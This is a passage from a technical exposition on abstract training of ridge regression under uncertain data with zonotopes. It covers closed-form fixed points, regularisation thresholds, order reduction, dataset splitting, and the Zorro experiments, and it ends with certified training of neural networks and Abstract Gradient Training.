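(On the way to this system, the preprint equates $X_R^\top X_R$ with $AX_R^\top X_RA^{-1}$, which is false for most $A$, and its next line has one $A$ and one $A^{-1}$ too many. The correct intermediate expression is simply $A\left((1-2\eta\lambda)I - \tfrac{2\eta}{n}X_R^\top X_R\right)A^{-1}$ times the vector of the $k_i\varepsilon'_i$, and the preprint's final equations agree with it. The preprint also calls the $k_i$ diameters, although they are half-widths.)

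Hu and colleagues say that the closed form avoids the build-up of approximation errors over many abstract steps. However, if the abstract run uses the same $A$ at every step and converges, it converges to exactly this box, so the closed form is no tighter than the limit of the run. The closed form also does not help when a run in the same coordinates diverges. If $C$ has a spectral radius of 1 or more and every entry of $c_0$ is positive, the argument in the previous section shows that no non-negative $k$ can satisfy the equation.

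The closed form saves time and reduces rounding error. Trying another $A$ is also quick, because each attempt means solving $d$ equations instead of repeating the whole run.

### One record with an uncertain feature

The one-record example has the feature $x = 1 + r\varepsilon$, the label 1 and $\lambda = 0$. The best weight is $1/x$ for each value of $x$, so the method is easy to check at every stage.

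At the midpoint $x = 1$, so $H = 1$ and $w_R = 1$. The midpoint model fits perfectly, which leaves only the second term of $w_D$:

$$w_D = 0 - r\varepsilon \cdot 1 = -r\varepsilon.$$

The multiplier of the fresh part is $U = 2r\varepsilon + r^2\varepsilon^2$, so $s = 2r + r^2$. The remaining higher-order terms are

$$a = (2r\varepsilon + r^2\varepsilon^2)(-r\varepsilon) + r^2\varepsilon^2 = -r^2\varepsilon^2 - r^3\varepsilon^3,$$

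so $b = r^2 + r^3$. The equation is $(1 - 2r - r^2)\,k = r^2 + r^3$, and therefore

$$k = \frac{r^2 + r^3}{1 - 2r - r^2}.$$

The computed weight is $1 - r\varepsilon \pm k$. The true weight differs from $1 - r\varepsilon$ by $r^2\varepsilon^2/(1 + r\varepsilon)$, which has maximum $r^2/(1-r)$, so the smallest $k$ that covers the difference is $r^2/(1-r)$.

| $r$ | $k$ | Smallest sufficient $k$ | Computed range | True range |
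|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.886 to 1.114 | 0.909 to 1.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.377 | 0.129 | 0.323 to 1.677 | 0.769 to 1.429 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 0.267 | −5 to 7 | 0.714 to 1.667 |

At $r = 0.1$ the result is good, even for individual datasets. If the feature is 0.9, the fixed point gives a range of weights from 1.086 to 1.114, which contains the correct weight of 1.111.

At $r = 0.4$ the numerator of $k$ is still only 0.224, but the denominator has fallen to 0.04. The denominator is a lower bound on $x^2$, which determines how strongly a gradient step pulls the weight towards its optimum. The true minimum of $x^2$ is $(1-r)^2 = 1 - 2r + r^2$, which is 0.36 at $r = 0.4$. The monomial rule gives 0.04 because it treats $\varepsilon^2$ as if it could be negative, and so subtracts $r^2$ instead of adding it.

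Above $r \approx 0.414$, where the iterated version diverges, the equation still has a solution, but it is negative, so it cannot be a half-width. A program that doesn't check the sign could return a wrong enclosure without warning, because a coefficient of $-k$ on a fresh symbol describes the same set as $k$. At $r = 0.9$, $k$ is about −0.96, and the form $1 - 0.9\varepsilon - 0.96\varepsilon'$ ranges from −0.86 to 2.86, while the true weight goes up to 10.

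### How much regularisation is enough

A valid solution is guaranteed if $B$ is *strictly diagonally dominant*, meaning that each diagonal entry is greater than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Because every off-diagonal entry of $B$ is zero or negative, $B$ then has an inverse without negative entries, so $k = B^{-1}b$ is non-negative for any non-negative $b$.

Regularisation can always bring this about, because it adds $n\lambda$ to every diagonal entry and changes no other entry of $B$. Solving the condition for $\lambda$ gives the threshold

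$$\beta = \frac1n \max_i\left(\sum_{j\neq i}|q_{ij}| + \sum_j s_{ij} - q_{ii}\right).$$

If $\beta$ is negative, even $\lambda = 0$ is sufficient. According to the preprint of *Learning from Uncertain Data*, $\beta$ is 0 for most of the examined real datasets whose midpoint features are not collinear. If $\beta$ is too high, splitting the uncertain dataset into smaller pieces lowers it.

The preprint states its theorem for $\lambda \geq \beta$, which is slightly too broad. The proof relies on a matrix being invertible whenever each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the other entries in its row, but the matrix can be singular when the two are equal.

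The one-record example provides a counterexample. Let $r = 0.5$, so that $s = 1.25$ and $\beta = 1.25 - 1 = 0.25$, and set $\lambda$ to exactly 0.25. Then $w_R = 1/1.25 = 0.8$ and $w_D = 0.8\,(0.5 - 0.8)\,\varepsilon = -0.24\varepsilon$. The higher-order terms without the fresh part are

$$a = -0.24\varepsilon^2 + 0.2\varepsilon^2 - 0.06\varepsilon^3 = -0.04\varepsilon^2 - 0.06\varepsilon^3,$$

so $b = 0.1$. The diagonal entry is $0.25 + 1 - 1.25 = 0$, and the equation becomes $0 \cdot k = 0.1$, which has no solution. With $\eta = 1/4$, the iterated version would add 0.05 to the half-width at every step forever. The theorem therefore needs $\lambda > \beta$.

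Satisfying the strict inequality is also not much help in practice near the threshold. At $\lambda = 0.26$ a solution exists, but the fresh part has a half-width of about 9.3, while the true optimal weights lie between 0.60 and 0.98. At $\lambda = 1$ the computed range is 0.33 to 0.67 and the true range is 0.40 to 0.50. These are bounds on different models, though, since regularisation at $\lambda = 1$ halves the midpoint weight.

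Diagonal dominance is sufficient but not necessary. For instance, if all the features are certain, $b$ is zero and $k = 0$ solves the system for any $\lambda$, even one below $\beta$. The fixed point is then $w_R + w_D$, which is exact. When every $b_i$ is positive, the program can skip the dominance test, solve the system and accept the result if no entry is negative, because by the spectral-radius argument a non-negative solution can then exist only if $C$ contracts.

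### Choosing the coordinates

The threshold depends on $A$. In the original coordinates, correlated features produce large off-diagonal entries $q_{ij}$, which all weaken diagonal dominance. In the three-feature example, $\beta$ is $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$, the same threshold as in the previous section.

If the rows of $A$ are perpendicular unit eigenvectors of $X_R^\top X_R$, then $Q$ is diagonal. Its entries are the eigenvalues $\mu_i$, and the condition reduces to

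$$n\lambda + \mu_i > \sum_j s_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The left side measures how sharply the loss at the midpoint dataset curves along direction $i$. The right side bounds how much the uncertain features could change the curvature matrix in that row. In the three-feature example the smallest $\mu_i/n$ is 0.2, so $\beta$ falls from 0.6 to −0.2 when the features are certain. The inequality can therefore hold with some uncertainty in the features even at $\lambda = 0$.

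For $Q$ alone, no coordinates do better than the eigenvectors. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue of a matrix differs from some row's diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of that row's off-diagonal entries. The smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ is the same for every $A$, so at least one row always has $q_{ii} - \sum_{j\neq i}|q_{ij}|$ no greater than this eigenvalue. With the eigenvectors as coordinates, the smallest such difference equals this eigenvalue. The eigenvectors also depend only on the midpoint features, so the program computes them once, whereas PCA on the generators would have to run again whenever the generators change.

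However, $S$ depends on $A$ too. A small example with two features shows both effects. Take four records with $\lambda = 0$, all labelled 1, and one uncertain cell:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + r\varepsilon & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_R^\top X_R = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalues 6 and 2. In the original coordinates, the matrix $B$ is

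$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 - 2r - r^2 & -(2 + r) \\ -(2+r) & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and along the eigenvectors it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 - 2r - \tfrac12 r^2 & -(r + \tfrac12 r^2) \\ -(r + \tfrac12 r^2) & 2 - \tfrac12 r^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal 2 is gone, but the uncertainty in the second row has risen from $r$ to $r + r^2$ because the uncertain feature contributes to both eigenvectors.

| Coordinates | $B$ strictly dominant for | Valid solution for | Fresh half-widths of the two weights at $r = 0.5$ |
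|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $r < 0.56$ | $r < 0.76$ | 0.145 and 0.101 |
| Eigenvectors | $r < 1$ | $r < 1.2$ | 0.074 and 0.074 |

The midpoint solution is $w_R = (1, 0)$, and at $r = 0.5$ both weights have the data term $-0.083\varepsilon$. The first weight's range is 0.84 to 1.16 when computed using the eigenvectors and 0.77 to 1.23 when computed in the original coordinates. Its true range is 0.88 to 1.03.

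At $r = 1$ with the eigenvectors, $\beta$ is exactly 0, and the system at $\lambda = \beta$ has a solution. The second row has no slack, but the first does, which is enough to make the matrix invertible. So the preprint's weak inequality fails in some cases but not all.

### Why the set contains every optimal model

A set that maps to itself need not contain anything of interest. The claim that an abstract fixed point contains all the optimal models rests on four premises:

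1. The set pairs every possible dataset with at least one weight vector. This holds because the affine forms give weights for every assignment of values to the data symbols.
2. The abstract step is sound for pairs of dataset and weights, so gradient descent that starts inside the fixed point never leaves it.
3. Gradient descent on each possible dataset converges to a unique optimum from every starting point. This requires a unique optimum and a learning rate below $1/(\lambda + \mu_{\max}/n)$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of that dataset's $X^\top X$.
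4. The set contains the limits of its sequences. Zonotopes have this property because each symbol ranges over $[-1, 1]$ with the end points included.

The learning rate in the third premise matters only in the proof, since finding the fixed point does not involve running gradient descent. The same box works for every small $\eta$, so one can choose a value that suits all the possible datasets.

For the closed form, a direct calculation gives the same conclusion without gradient descent. Take any possible dataset with an optimal weight vector $w^*$, and let $u = A(w^* - w_R - w_D)$ be its distance from the linear part in the box's coordinates. The gradient vanishes at $w^*$, so $(X^\top X + n\lambda I)w^* = X^\top y$. Inserting the splits of $X$ and $y$, and cancelling the terms that define $w_R$ and $w_D$, leaves

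$$(n\lambda I + Q)\,u = -AUA^{-1}u - Aa.$$

For every assignment of the data symbols, the entries of $AUA^{-1}$ are at most $s_{ij}$ in absolute value and those of $Aa$ at most $b_i$. Taking absolute values in each row therefore gives

$$(n\lambda + q_{ii})|u_i| \leq \sum_{j\neq i}|q_{ij}||u_j| + \sum_j s_{ij}|u_j| + b_i,$$

or $B|u| \leq b$. If $B$ has an inverse without negative entries, multiplying by it preserves the inequality, so $|u| \leq B^{-1}b = k$. The optimal weights therefore lie inside the box.

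The sign check is essential because dividing by a negative $B$ reverses the inequality, which then puts no upper limit on $|u|$. This happens in the one-record example at $r = 0.9$, where $B = -1.61$.

Strict dominance of $B$ also guarantees that every possible dataset has exactly one optimal model, even at $\lambda = 0$. If a dataset had two optimal weight vectors, applying the same steps to their difference $u$ would give $B|u| \leq 0$ and hence $u = 0$.

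### What the method relies on

The closed forms require a quadratic loss. For a fixed dataset, the gradient of ridge regression is linear in the weights, so setting it to zero gives linear equations. In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss depends on the weights, and even the midpoint model has no closed form. One could start from a numerical solution and bound the rest with Lagrange remainders, but the equation for the half-widths would then generally be non-linear.

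Gradient descent must use the full batch (all the records) at every step. Stochastic gradient descent uses a random selection of records at each step, and with a constant learning rate it usually keeps moving around the optimum instead of settling there. If all the data are certain, the fixed point is a single weight vector, and a stochastic run will normally stop at different weights. The fixed point covers any procedure that reaches the optimum, including solving the ridge equations directly, but it may not cover a model from a full-batch run that stopped early.

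The optimum must also be unique. If two columns of the midpoint data are identical and $\lambda$ is zero, the midpoint dataset has infinitely many optimal models and $H$ has no inverse, so the method fails visibly. Any $\lambda > 0$ restores uniqueness, but the fixed point may still require a larger $\lambda$.

Finally, $\lambda$ and the preparation of the data have to be the same for every possible dataset. Analysts often choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out records, and filling in the missing values differently could change the choice. They also often rescale each column by its mean and standard deviation. If a column has a missing value, both statistics depend on it, so every cell in the rescaled column becomes a non-linear function of that value. The analyst can avoid this by fixing the scaling constants in advance. Otherwise the rescaled column has to be linearised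 before training, which introduces new error symbols and so adds uncertainty to the data.

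## What precision costs: splitting, symbol budgets and measured results

Order reduction and linearisation lose precision. A program can recover some of it by storing more error symbols, merging them less often, keeping some products of symbols, or splitting the dataset into smaller pieces. These methods act on different errors, so using the wrong one recovers no precision.

### More symbols, merged less often

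So far the reduction has merged all the fresh symbols at every step, leaving one per weight. A program with spare memory can store more symbols, but the benefit depends on when it merges them. In the earlier three-feature example, every gradient step adds a new independent error of up to 0.001 to each weight, and the program boxes errors in the original coordinates.

| Schedule | Largest number of fresh symbols | Half-width after 200 steps |
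|---|---|---|
| Box everything at every step | 6 | 1,900 |
| Keep the last 50 steps' errors, box older ones at every step | 156 | 51 |
| Box everything every 20 steps | 63 | 0.13 |
| Never merge | 600 | 0.064 |

Keeping the errors from the last 50 steps uses more than twice as many symbols as boxing every 20 steps, but the result is about 400 times worse. The program still boxes the older errors again at every step, enlarging their box by 6% each time, so the extra symbols only delay the growth. When it boxes every 20 steps instead, the gradient step acts on the same generators 20 times in a row, and the old box ends up 11% smaller even after the next boxing.

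An appendix to *Learning from Uncertain Data* mentions the common rule of merging the symbols with the smallest coefficients. In training these are often the oldest, because gradient descent has had the most time to shrink them. But gradient descent shrinks some directions more than others. After 50 steps, a generator in this example has almost no component along $(1,1,1)$, so it lies close to a plane at an angle to the axes, and an axis-parallel box fits such generators badly. Boxing them once loses little precision because they are small, but the losses accumulate if the program does it at every step.

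Rego and Silvestre, in *A Novel and Efficient Order Reduction for both Constrained Convex Generators and Constrained Zonotopes*, combine both ideas to estimate the state of a physical system. Their program reduces the set when a trigger condition holds instead of at every step. It ranks the generators by size, keeps the largest and encloses the rest in an ellipsoid. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so wrapping adds no error to this part of the set. If the starting cube in the three-feature example without new errors were enclosed in a ball of radius $\sqrt3$, the first weight's half-width after 200 steps would be 0.025, compared with 0.023 without merging and 0.029 with boxes along the eigenvectors. When new errors arrive, the program has to enclose the set again, because the sum of an ellipsoid and a box is not an ellipsoid.

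Experiments outside training suggest that a larger budget helps some reduction methods and not others. In one scenario from Krsmanović and colleagues, Combastel's method failed at order 3 but completed the runs at orders 5, 10 and 20, while PCA and Scott's method failed at all four orders. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) tests six reductions for runtime monitoring, which checks a system's data stream against a specification while the system runs. With a fixed number of symbols, the error increased over time for all six, fastest for PCA.

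Raising the budget of fresh symbols does not reduce the error from linearisation. The one-record example has a single weight, so boxing its fresh part loses nothing, yet the sets still diverge once $r$ reaches 0.414.

### Keeping some products of symbols

A program can also linearise less by keeping all products of data symbols up to degree $m$ in the weights and replacing only the others. *Sparse polynomial zonotopes*, which Kochdumper and Althoff proposed in 2020 for reachability analysis, suit this purpose. They store only the monomials that occur, each with its list of exponents, and keep a separate set of independent symbols for everything else.

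In the one-record example with $\lambda = 0$, the fixed point then contains the Taylor expansion of $1/x$ up to degree $m$. The fresh part only has to cover what the expansion leaves out, so its half-width falls to

$$k = \frac{r^{m+1} + r^{m+2}}{1 - 2r - r^2}.$$

For $m = 1$ this is the formula from the previous section.

| Terms kept up to degree | $k$ at $r = 0.3$ | $k$ at $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
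| 1 | 0.377 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.057 |

At $r = 0.3$, one quadratic term removes most of the excess. At $r = 0.4$, it still leaves a range of −1.5 to 3.8 because it changes only the numerator. The denominator stays at 0.04 because it comes from products of the uncertain feature with fresh symbols, and the program still linearises those products. Above $r \approx 0.414$, there is no valid solution however many terms the program keeps.

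Getting $k$ below 0.1 at $r = 0.4$ requires every term of degree one to six. There are six such terms with one data symbol and 8,007 with ten. Predictions also become polynomials in the data symbols, and finding their exact range is the NP-hard problem described in the section on linearisation.

### Splitting the dataset

Splitting improves both the numerator and the denominator. The program divides the set of possible datasets into smaller subsets, computes a fixed point for each and combines the results. This is sound because every possible dataset belongs to at least one subset.

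In the one-record example, let a piece have midpoint $c$ and half-width $h$, and write $q = h/c$. The closed form then gives the range

$$\frac1c\left(1 \pm \frac{q(1-q)}{1-2q-q^2}\right).$$

At $r = 0.4$ the feature lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Cutting this interval in half is enough to make the result useful:

| Feature | $q$ | Computed range of the weight | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.40 | −5 to 7 | 0.714 to 1.667 |
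| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.714 to 1.786 | 1.000 to 1.667 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.652 to 1.014 | 0.714 to 1.000 |

Together the halves give a range of 0.652 to 1.786. Four equal pieces give 0.704 to 1.681, within about 0.015 of the true range at each end.

The program needs fewer pieces if their widths can differ. At $r = 0.9$ the feature lies between 0.1 and 1.9, and a piece has a valid solution only if $q$ is below 0.414, which means that its upper end is less than about 2.41 times its lower end. Equal pieces must all be narrow enough to meet this condition at the interval's low end, so the program needs 13. If the pieces widen as the feature grows, four are enough.

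Splitting the range of each of $p$ data symbols into $m$ parts gives $m^p$ pieces, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of uncertain cells. Ten uncertain cells make 1,024 pieces when halved and 1,048,576 when quartered. For small uncertainties, halving every radius reduces the fresh part by a factor of about four, so a hundredfold reduction would require splitting each range into about ten parts, which makes $10^{10}$ pieces. The pieces are independent, so a program can process them in parallel, or one after another without extra memory. It can also split only the most influential cells. Halving three of the ten makes eight pieces.

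Appendix J of *Learning from Uncertain Data*, which introduces splitting for abstract training, reverses the base and exponent when it gives the number of pieces as $d^m$ for a $d$-dimensional zonotope. That formula would give 100 pieces instead of 1,024 for ten cells cut in half, and only 1 for a single cell, however finely it is cut. The appendix also says that the number of pieces can be exponential in the dimension, which fits $m^p$.

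The appendix also gives a formula for how finely to split, which can produce too few pieces. It sets the scale of the pieces relative to the whole to the smallest eigenvalue of $X_R^\top X_R$ divided by $d$ times the largest entry of $S$. But each piece has its own midpoint and therefore its own eigenvalues. At $r = 0.9$, the numerator and denominator for the undivided set are 1 and 2.61, which gives three pieces. The lowest piece then covers features from 0.1 to 0.7. Its $\beta$, the threshold that $\lambda$ must exceed, is 0.17, so there is still no guarantee at $\lambda = 0$, and in fact no valid solution. A program should therefore check every piece and split further where necessary.

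If the feature's range includes zero, no amount of splitting works at $\lambda = 0$, because every weight is optimal when the feature is exactly zero. Any positive $\lambda$ avoids this problem, although a small $\lambda$ may require very fine pieces.

### Joining the pieces again

The appendix merges the fixed points of the pieces into one zonotope with a *join*, an operation that encloses the union of several zonotopes. This can undo much of the gain. Written in the original data symbol, the two halves of the worked example are

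$$0.938 - 0.625\varepsilon \pm 0.223 \quad (\varepsilon \leq 0), \qquad 0.972 - 0.278\varepsilon \pm 0.042 \quad (\varepsilon \geq 0).$$

A single affine form has only one slope for both. The form with the smallest fresh coefficient is about $0.988 - 0.525\varepsilon \pm 0.273$. It lowers the bottom of the range from 0.652 to 0.19 and leaves the top at about 1.79. A join could instead drop $\varepsilon$ and keep the range of 0.652 to 1.786, but it would lose the link between the weight and the feature.

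For predictions, the program can avoid the join by computing a prediction interval from each piece and reporting the smallest lower end and the largest upper end. It then has to store all the pieces and go through them for every prediction.

### What the experiments with Zorro measured

*Learning from Uncertain Data* (NeurIPS 2024) tests Zorro on two real datasets. MPG covers the 392 cars from the section on linearisation, and Insurance covers the medical charges of 1,338 people. The experiments use 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing, with random errors injected into the training data. They vary the share of uncertain records and the *uncertainty radius*, which here means the full width of an uncertain cell's interval as a fraction of the feature's domain. Each experiment ran five times with different random seeds.

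The main measure is the share of test predictions whose interval is narrow enough to count as robust. The width limit is 5% of the label range for MPG and 0.8% for Insurance. Because the enclosures are sound, the measured share can be too low but not too high. It varied most between seeds when it was near one half. Almost every prediction is robust when there is little uncertainty and almost none is when there is a lot, whichever records are uncertain.

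One experiment compares Zorro with the interval method of *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, by Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni. Only the labels are uncertain, because the interval method cannot handle uncertain features. Zorro certified more predictions throughout. In some settings at the larger radii, it certified every prediction while the interval method failed to certify most of them.

A two-record example shows where the intervals lose precision. A line passes through points at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, whose labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. Its intercept is $y_1$ and its slope is $y_2 - y_1$, so its prediction at $x = 0.5$ is the average of the labels, which lies within ±1. Interval arithmetic gives ±1 for the intercept and ±2 for the slope, and so ±2 for the prediction.

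The comparison is good evidence for affine forms, and it mainly measures how much precision interval arithmetic loses. It does not test linearisation or order reduction, because the intervals Zorro computes are exact up to rounding when only the labels are uncertain.

The runs with uncertain car weights, described in the section on linearisation, test both operations but do not show the separate effect of each, because the paper compares neither different linearisation rules nor different coordinates for the box. They also test the closed form rather than a long abstract run, so they provide little evidence of how errors accumulate over many reductions.

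In the same section, *Learning from Uncertain Data* makes a more direct comparison, between Zorro's range for the test loss and the true range. It also reports that the number of features does not affect the gap between them. Where there are too many datasets to enumerate, it samples 1,000 or 10,000 of them. Part of the gap may come from evaluating the loss, because the squared error multiplies the uncertain weights by one another and the program has to bound those products too.

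Both checks can make Zorro look looser than it is. Samples rarely come near the extremes. If ten cells are drawn uniformly, the chance that all ten fall in the top tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. Enumeration has a similar weakness when the cells are continuous, because it can cover only finitely many values, and the end points are not always the extremes. *Certifying Retraining Regret through Residual Structure* (Li, 2026) gives an example with three records, one of which has label 0 and a feature $t$ between −1 and 1. At $\lambda = 1/3$ the optimal weight of this feature is $1/(2 + t^2)$. Both end points give 1/3, while $t = 0$ gives 1/2. Testing only the end points would therefore suggest that the uncertainty has no effect on the model.

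Another experiment varies $\lambda$ on MPG with uncertain features and labels. Increasing $\lambda$ made more predictions robust. The worst-case test loss was generally lowest at a small positive value such as 0.02 or 0.025, especially when many records were uncertain. Robustness alone is a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$, because a very large $\lambda$ pushes every weight towards zero, which makes every prediction robust even if it is inaccurate. The worst-case loss is a better guide, but it is an upper bound computed from the enclosure. Regularisation tightens the enclosure as well as changing the models, so the $\lambda$ that minimises this bound may not minimise the true worst-case loss.

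The paper also examines the coefficient of a treatment variable, which is used to estimate a causal effect. Filling in missing values from the most similar records sometimes gave this coefficient the wrong sign. Zorro's range is guaranteed to contain the coefficient that the true data would give, provided the assumed intervals contain the true values. If the range includes both signs, the analyst at least knows that the data do not show whether the effect is positive or negative.

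The paper calls its method efficient but reports no run times, only that Zorro uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic calculation, on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. None of its experiments use splitting. The number of monomials gives a rough idea of the computation required. If $p$ records each have one uncertain cell in the same column, the higher-order terms contain up to $p(p+1)/2 + p^2$ different monomials. That is about 1,500 when a tenth of the MPG training records are uncertain and about 147,000 when all of them are.

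### Searching over models instead of datasets

Li studies the same setting, ridge regression with interval-valued features, but asks only how far a fixed model's loss could exceed that of a model retrained on the true data. Li calls this difference *regret* and bounds its largest value over all possible datasets. If the bound is small, the analyst can stop collecting better data. With Li's scaling of the loss, a bound of $H$ also means that every optimal weight vector lies within $\sqrt{H/\lambda}$ of the fixed model.

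The method avoids the $m^p$ pieces by searching over the retrained model. For any candidate model, the loss difference is a sum with one term per record, plus a penalty that does not depend on the data. The method can therefore find the worst values for each record separately, and the work for a record with $k$ uncertain cells grows only slightly faster than $k$. However, the number of search points grows exponentially with the number of directions in which the model can move.

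To keep that number small, Li restricts the search to a few directions and bounds what the others could add. This works well when the uncertain features belong to records that the fixed model already fits closely, because changing those features has little effect on the regret. In tests on four real-world tasks, Li's program used three search directions and bounded the regret to within $10^{-5}$ in all twenty instances. Another test was to determine whether an analyst could stop collecting data in each of fifteen cases. The restricted search settled thirteen in ten seconds. A refinement that also subdivides the set of possible datasets settled all fifteen within 92 seconds.

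## Neural networks: why certified training mostly uses intervals or exact optimisation

Zorro is limited to linear models with a squared loss. For neural networks, methods that bound the effect of altered training data have mostly kept an interval for each parameter or passed the problem to an exact solver. Zonotopes are also used in neural network training, but usually for a different purpose.

### Two meanings of certified training

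*Certified training* can mean abstract training, which bounds all the models that altered training data could produce. In work on neural networks, it more often means training a single model to withstand altered inputs. The training data are assumed to be correct, and the inputs are altered after training, for instance when a sensor adds noise to an image or an attacker slightly changes its pixels.

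Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, use zonotopes to train such a model. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program replaces a training input with a box that contains every permitted alteration of it.
2. It passes this box through the network as a zonotope. The weights are known numbers, so the linear layers are exact and only the activation functions need an enclosure.
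3. It computes a loss from the enclosure of the outputs. The loss depends on the enclosure's position, for accuracy, and on its size, for robustness.
4. It updates the weights, which remain single numbers.

Earlier methods also pass sets through the network, but compute only one gradient from them. Interval bound propagation uses the worst output within interval bounds, and DiffAI does the same with the tighter bounds of a zonotope. SABR starts from a smaller input region, because large approximation errors can make the trained network perform poorly. Koller and colleagues compute a separate gradient for every possible output and choose these gradients so that training shrinks the enclosure. A network with small output sets is easier to verify afterwards, so a fast algorithm may be enough and recursive splitting, which can take exponential time, may not be needed.

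Error symbols do not accumulate across training steps, because each step builds its zonotopes afresh. In a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, where each input and neuron contributes at most one symbol, the output has at most 1,084 symbols at every step. Errors do not accumulate either. A loose enclosure worsens the gradient for one step, but the next step starts from exact weights.

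Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train a network to be a *barrier certificate* for a physical system. A barrier certificate is a function that is positive on all unsafe states, is not positive on any starting state, and decreases along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. No path from a starting state can then reach an unsafe one. They enclose the function's values and rates of change with zonotopes, and a training loss of zero proves that all three conditions hold.

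The states where the function equals zero change whenever the weights do, so the program encloses them again in every training iteration. The proof uses only the enclosures for the final weights. In abstract training, by contrast, each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, so a loss of precision at any step affects the result.

### What a network adds to the gradient

In abstract training, a network's weights are uncertain as well as its data. Layer $k$ multiplies its input $z^{(k-1)}$ by a weight matrix, adds a vector and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each coordinate:

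$$u^{(k)} = W^{(k)}z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma(u^{(k)}).$$

Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss $L$ from the last layer to the first:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u^{(k)}} = \sigma'(u^{(k)}) \circ \frac{\partial L}{\partial z^{(k)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z^{(k-1)}} = (W^{(k)})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial u^{(k)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{(k)}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u^{(k)}}\,(z^{(k-1)})^\top,$$

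where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Every product in these formulas can involve two uncertain quantities.

Even without activation functions, the number of uncertain factors rises with depth. With a squared loss and $K$ layers, the gradient contains products of $2K - 1$ weights and two features. Ridge regression is the case $K = 1$, where $X^\top X w$ has three factors, while a network with three layers has seven.

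In ridge regression, known features make every step exact, however uncertain the labels are. This is no longer true with two layers. Take the smallest such network, which predicts $w_2w_1x$, with the feature $x = 1$ and the label $1 + 0.2\varepsilon$. Both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta = 1/4$. After one step both are $0.6875 + 0.05\varepsilon$, so the prediction is

$$w_2w_1 \approx 0.473 + 0.069\varepsilon + 0.0025\varepsilon^2.$$

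The next gradient multiplies this by a weight again and so contains $\varepsilon^3$.

The general linearisation rules can handle such products, but activation functions need other enclosures. A common activation function is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), $\max(0, u)$, which is affine if $u$ is certainly positive or certainly negative. If $u$ ranges from $-r$ to $r$, the best affine approximation is $\tfrac12u + \tfrac14r$, with an error of up to $\tfrac14r$. This error is proportional to the uncertainty, whereas the error of a linearised product is proportional to the square of the uncertainty.

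The derivative of ReLU causes more trouble, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 0$. When the range of $u$ crosses 0, the derivative takes both values however small $r$ is, so every affine enclosure of it has an error of at least ½. In a large batch, this happens at a given neuron for only some records, and their share falls as $r$ shrinks. The average error therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $r$, not $r^2$.

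Classification usually adds the *softmax* function, which turns the network's outputs, called logits, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_m}},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the logits of the $m$ classes.

If ten logits each lie between −1 and 1, each probability can range from about 0.015 to 0.45. The ten upper bounds add up to 4.5, and intervals cannot express the constraint that the probabilities themselves always add up to 1.

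Zonotopes rely on linear bounds, and Sosnin and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that linear bounds on softmax may be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial range from 0 to 1. The trivial range is itself a linear bound with slope zero, so the looseness must come from the formulas in use, not from linear bounds in general. A zonotope method would still have to use those formulas or find better ones.

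### Memory per parameter

A zonotope over all the parameters also needs a lot of memory. For a small network with 100,000 parameters, a zonotope of order 1 has 100,000 generators with 100,000 entries each. A dense generator matrix then has $10^{10}$ entries and takes 40 GB at 32 bits per entry. Intervals take two numbers per parameter, or 0.8 MB. With a million parameters, the matrix would take 4 TB and the intervals 8 MB.

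A box aligned with the parameter axes needs no more memory than intervals, because its generator matrix is diagonal. But this kind of box grew 115,000-fold in the three-feature example while ordinary training converged. A box in better coordinates generally needs a dense matrix. The data symbols add another 24 GB if there is one for each of 60,000 training records, and more if each record has many uncertain features.

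Memory alone does not rule out zonotopes for very small networks. A network with ten inputs, 50 hidden neurons and one output has 601 parameters, and a square generator matrix for it takes only 1.4 MB. A training step needs more memory. In the worst case, linearising ReLU alone adds one error symbol per record and hidden neuron, so a batch of 10,000 records adds 500,000 symbols, which would take about 1.2 GB before order reduction.

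### Abstract Gradient Training

Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids these costs by keeping only a lower bound $\theta_L$ and an upper bound $\theta_U$ for each parameter. Both start at the parameter's known initial value. For every batch of training records, the program then does the following:

1. It bounds the network's outputs for each record, over all weights within the current intervals and all permitted alterations of the record.
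2. It propagates intervals backwards through the network to bound each record's gradient. Where a neuron's input could have either sign, the derivative of ReLU gets the interval $[0, 1]$.
3. It combines the records' gradients into bounds $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ on the average gradient.
4. It updates the intervals with
$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \eta\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \eta\Delta_L.$$

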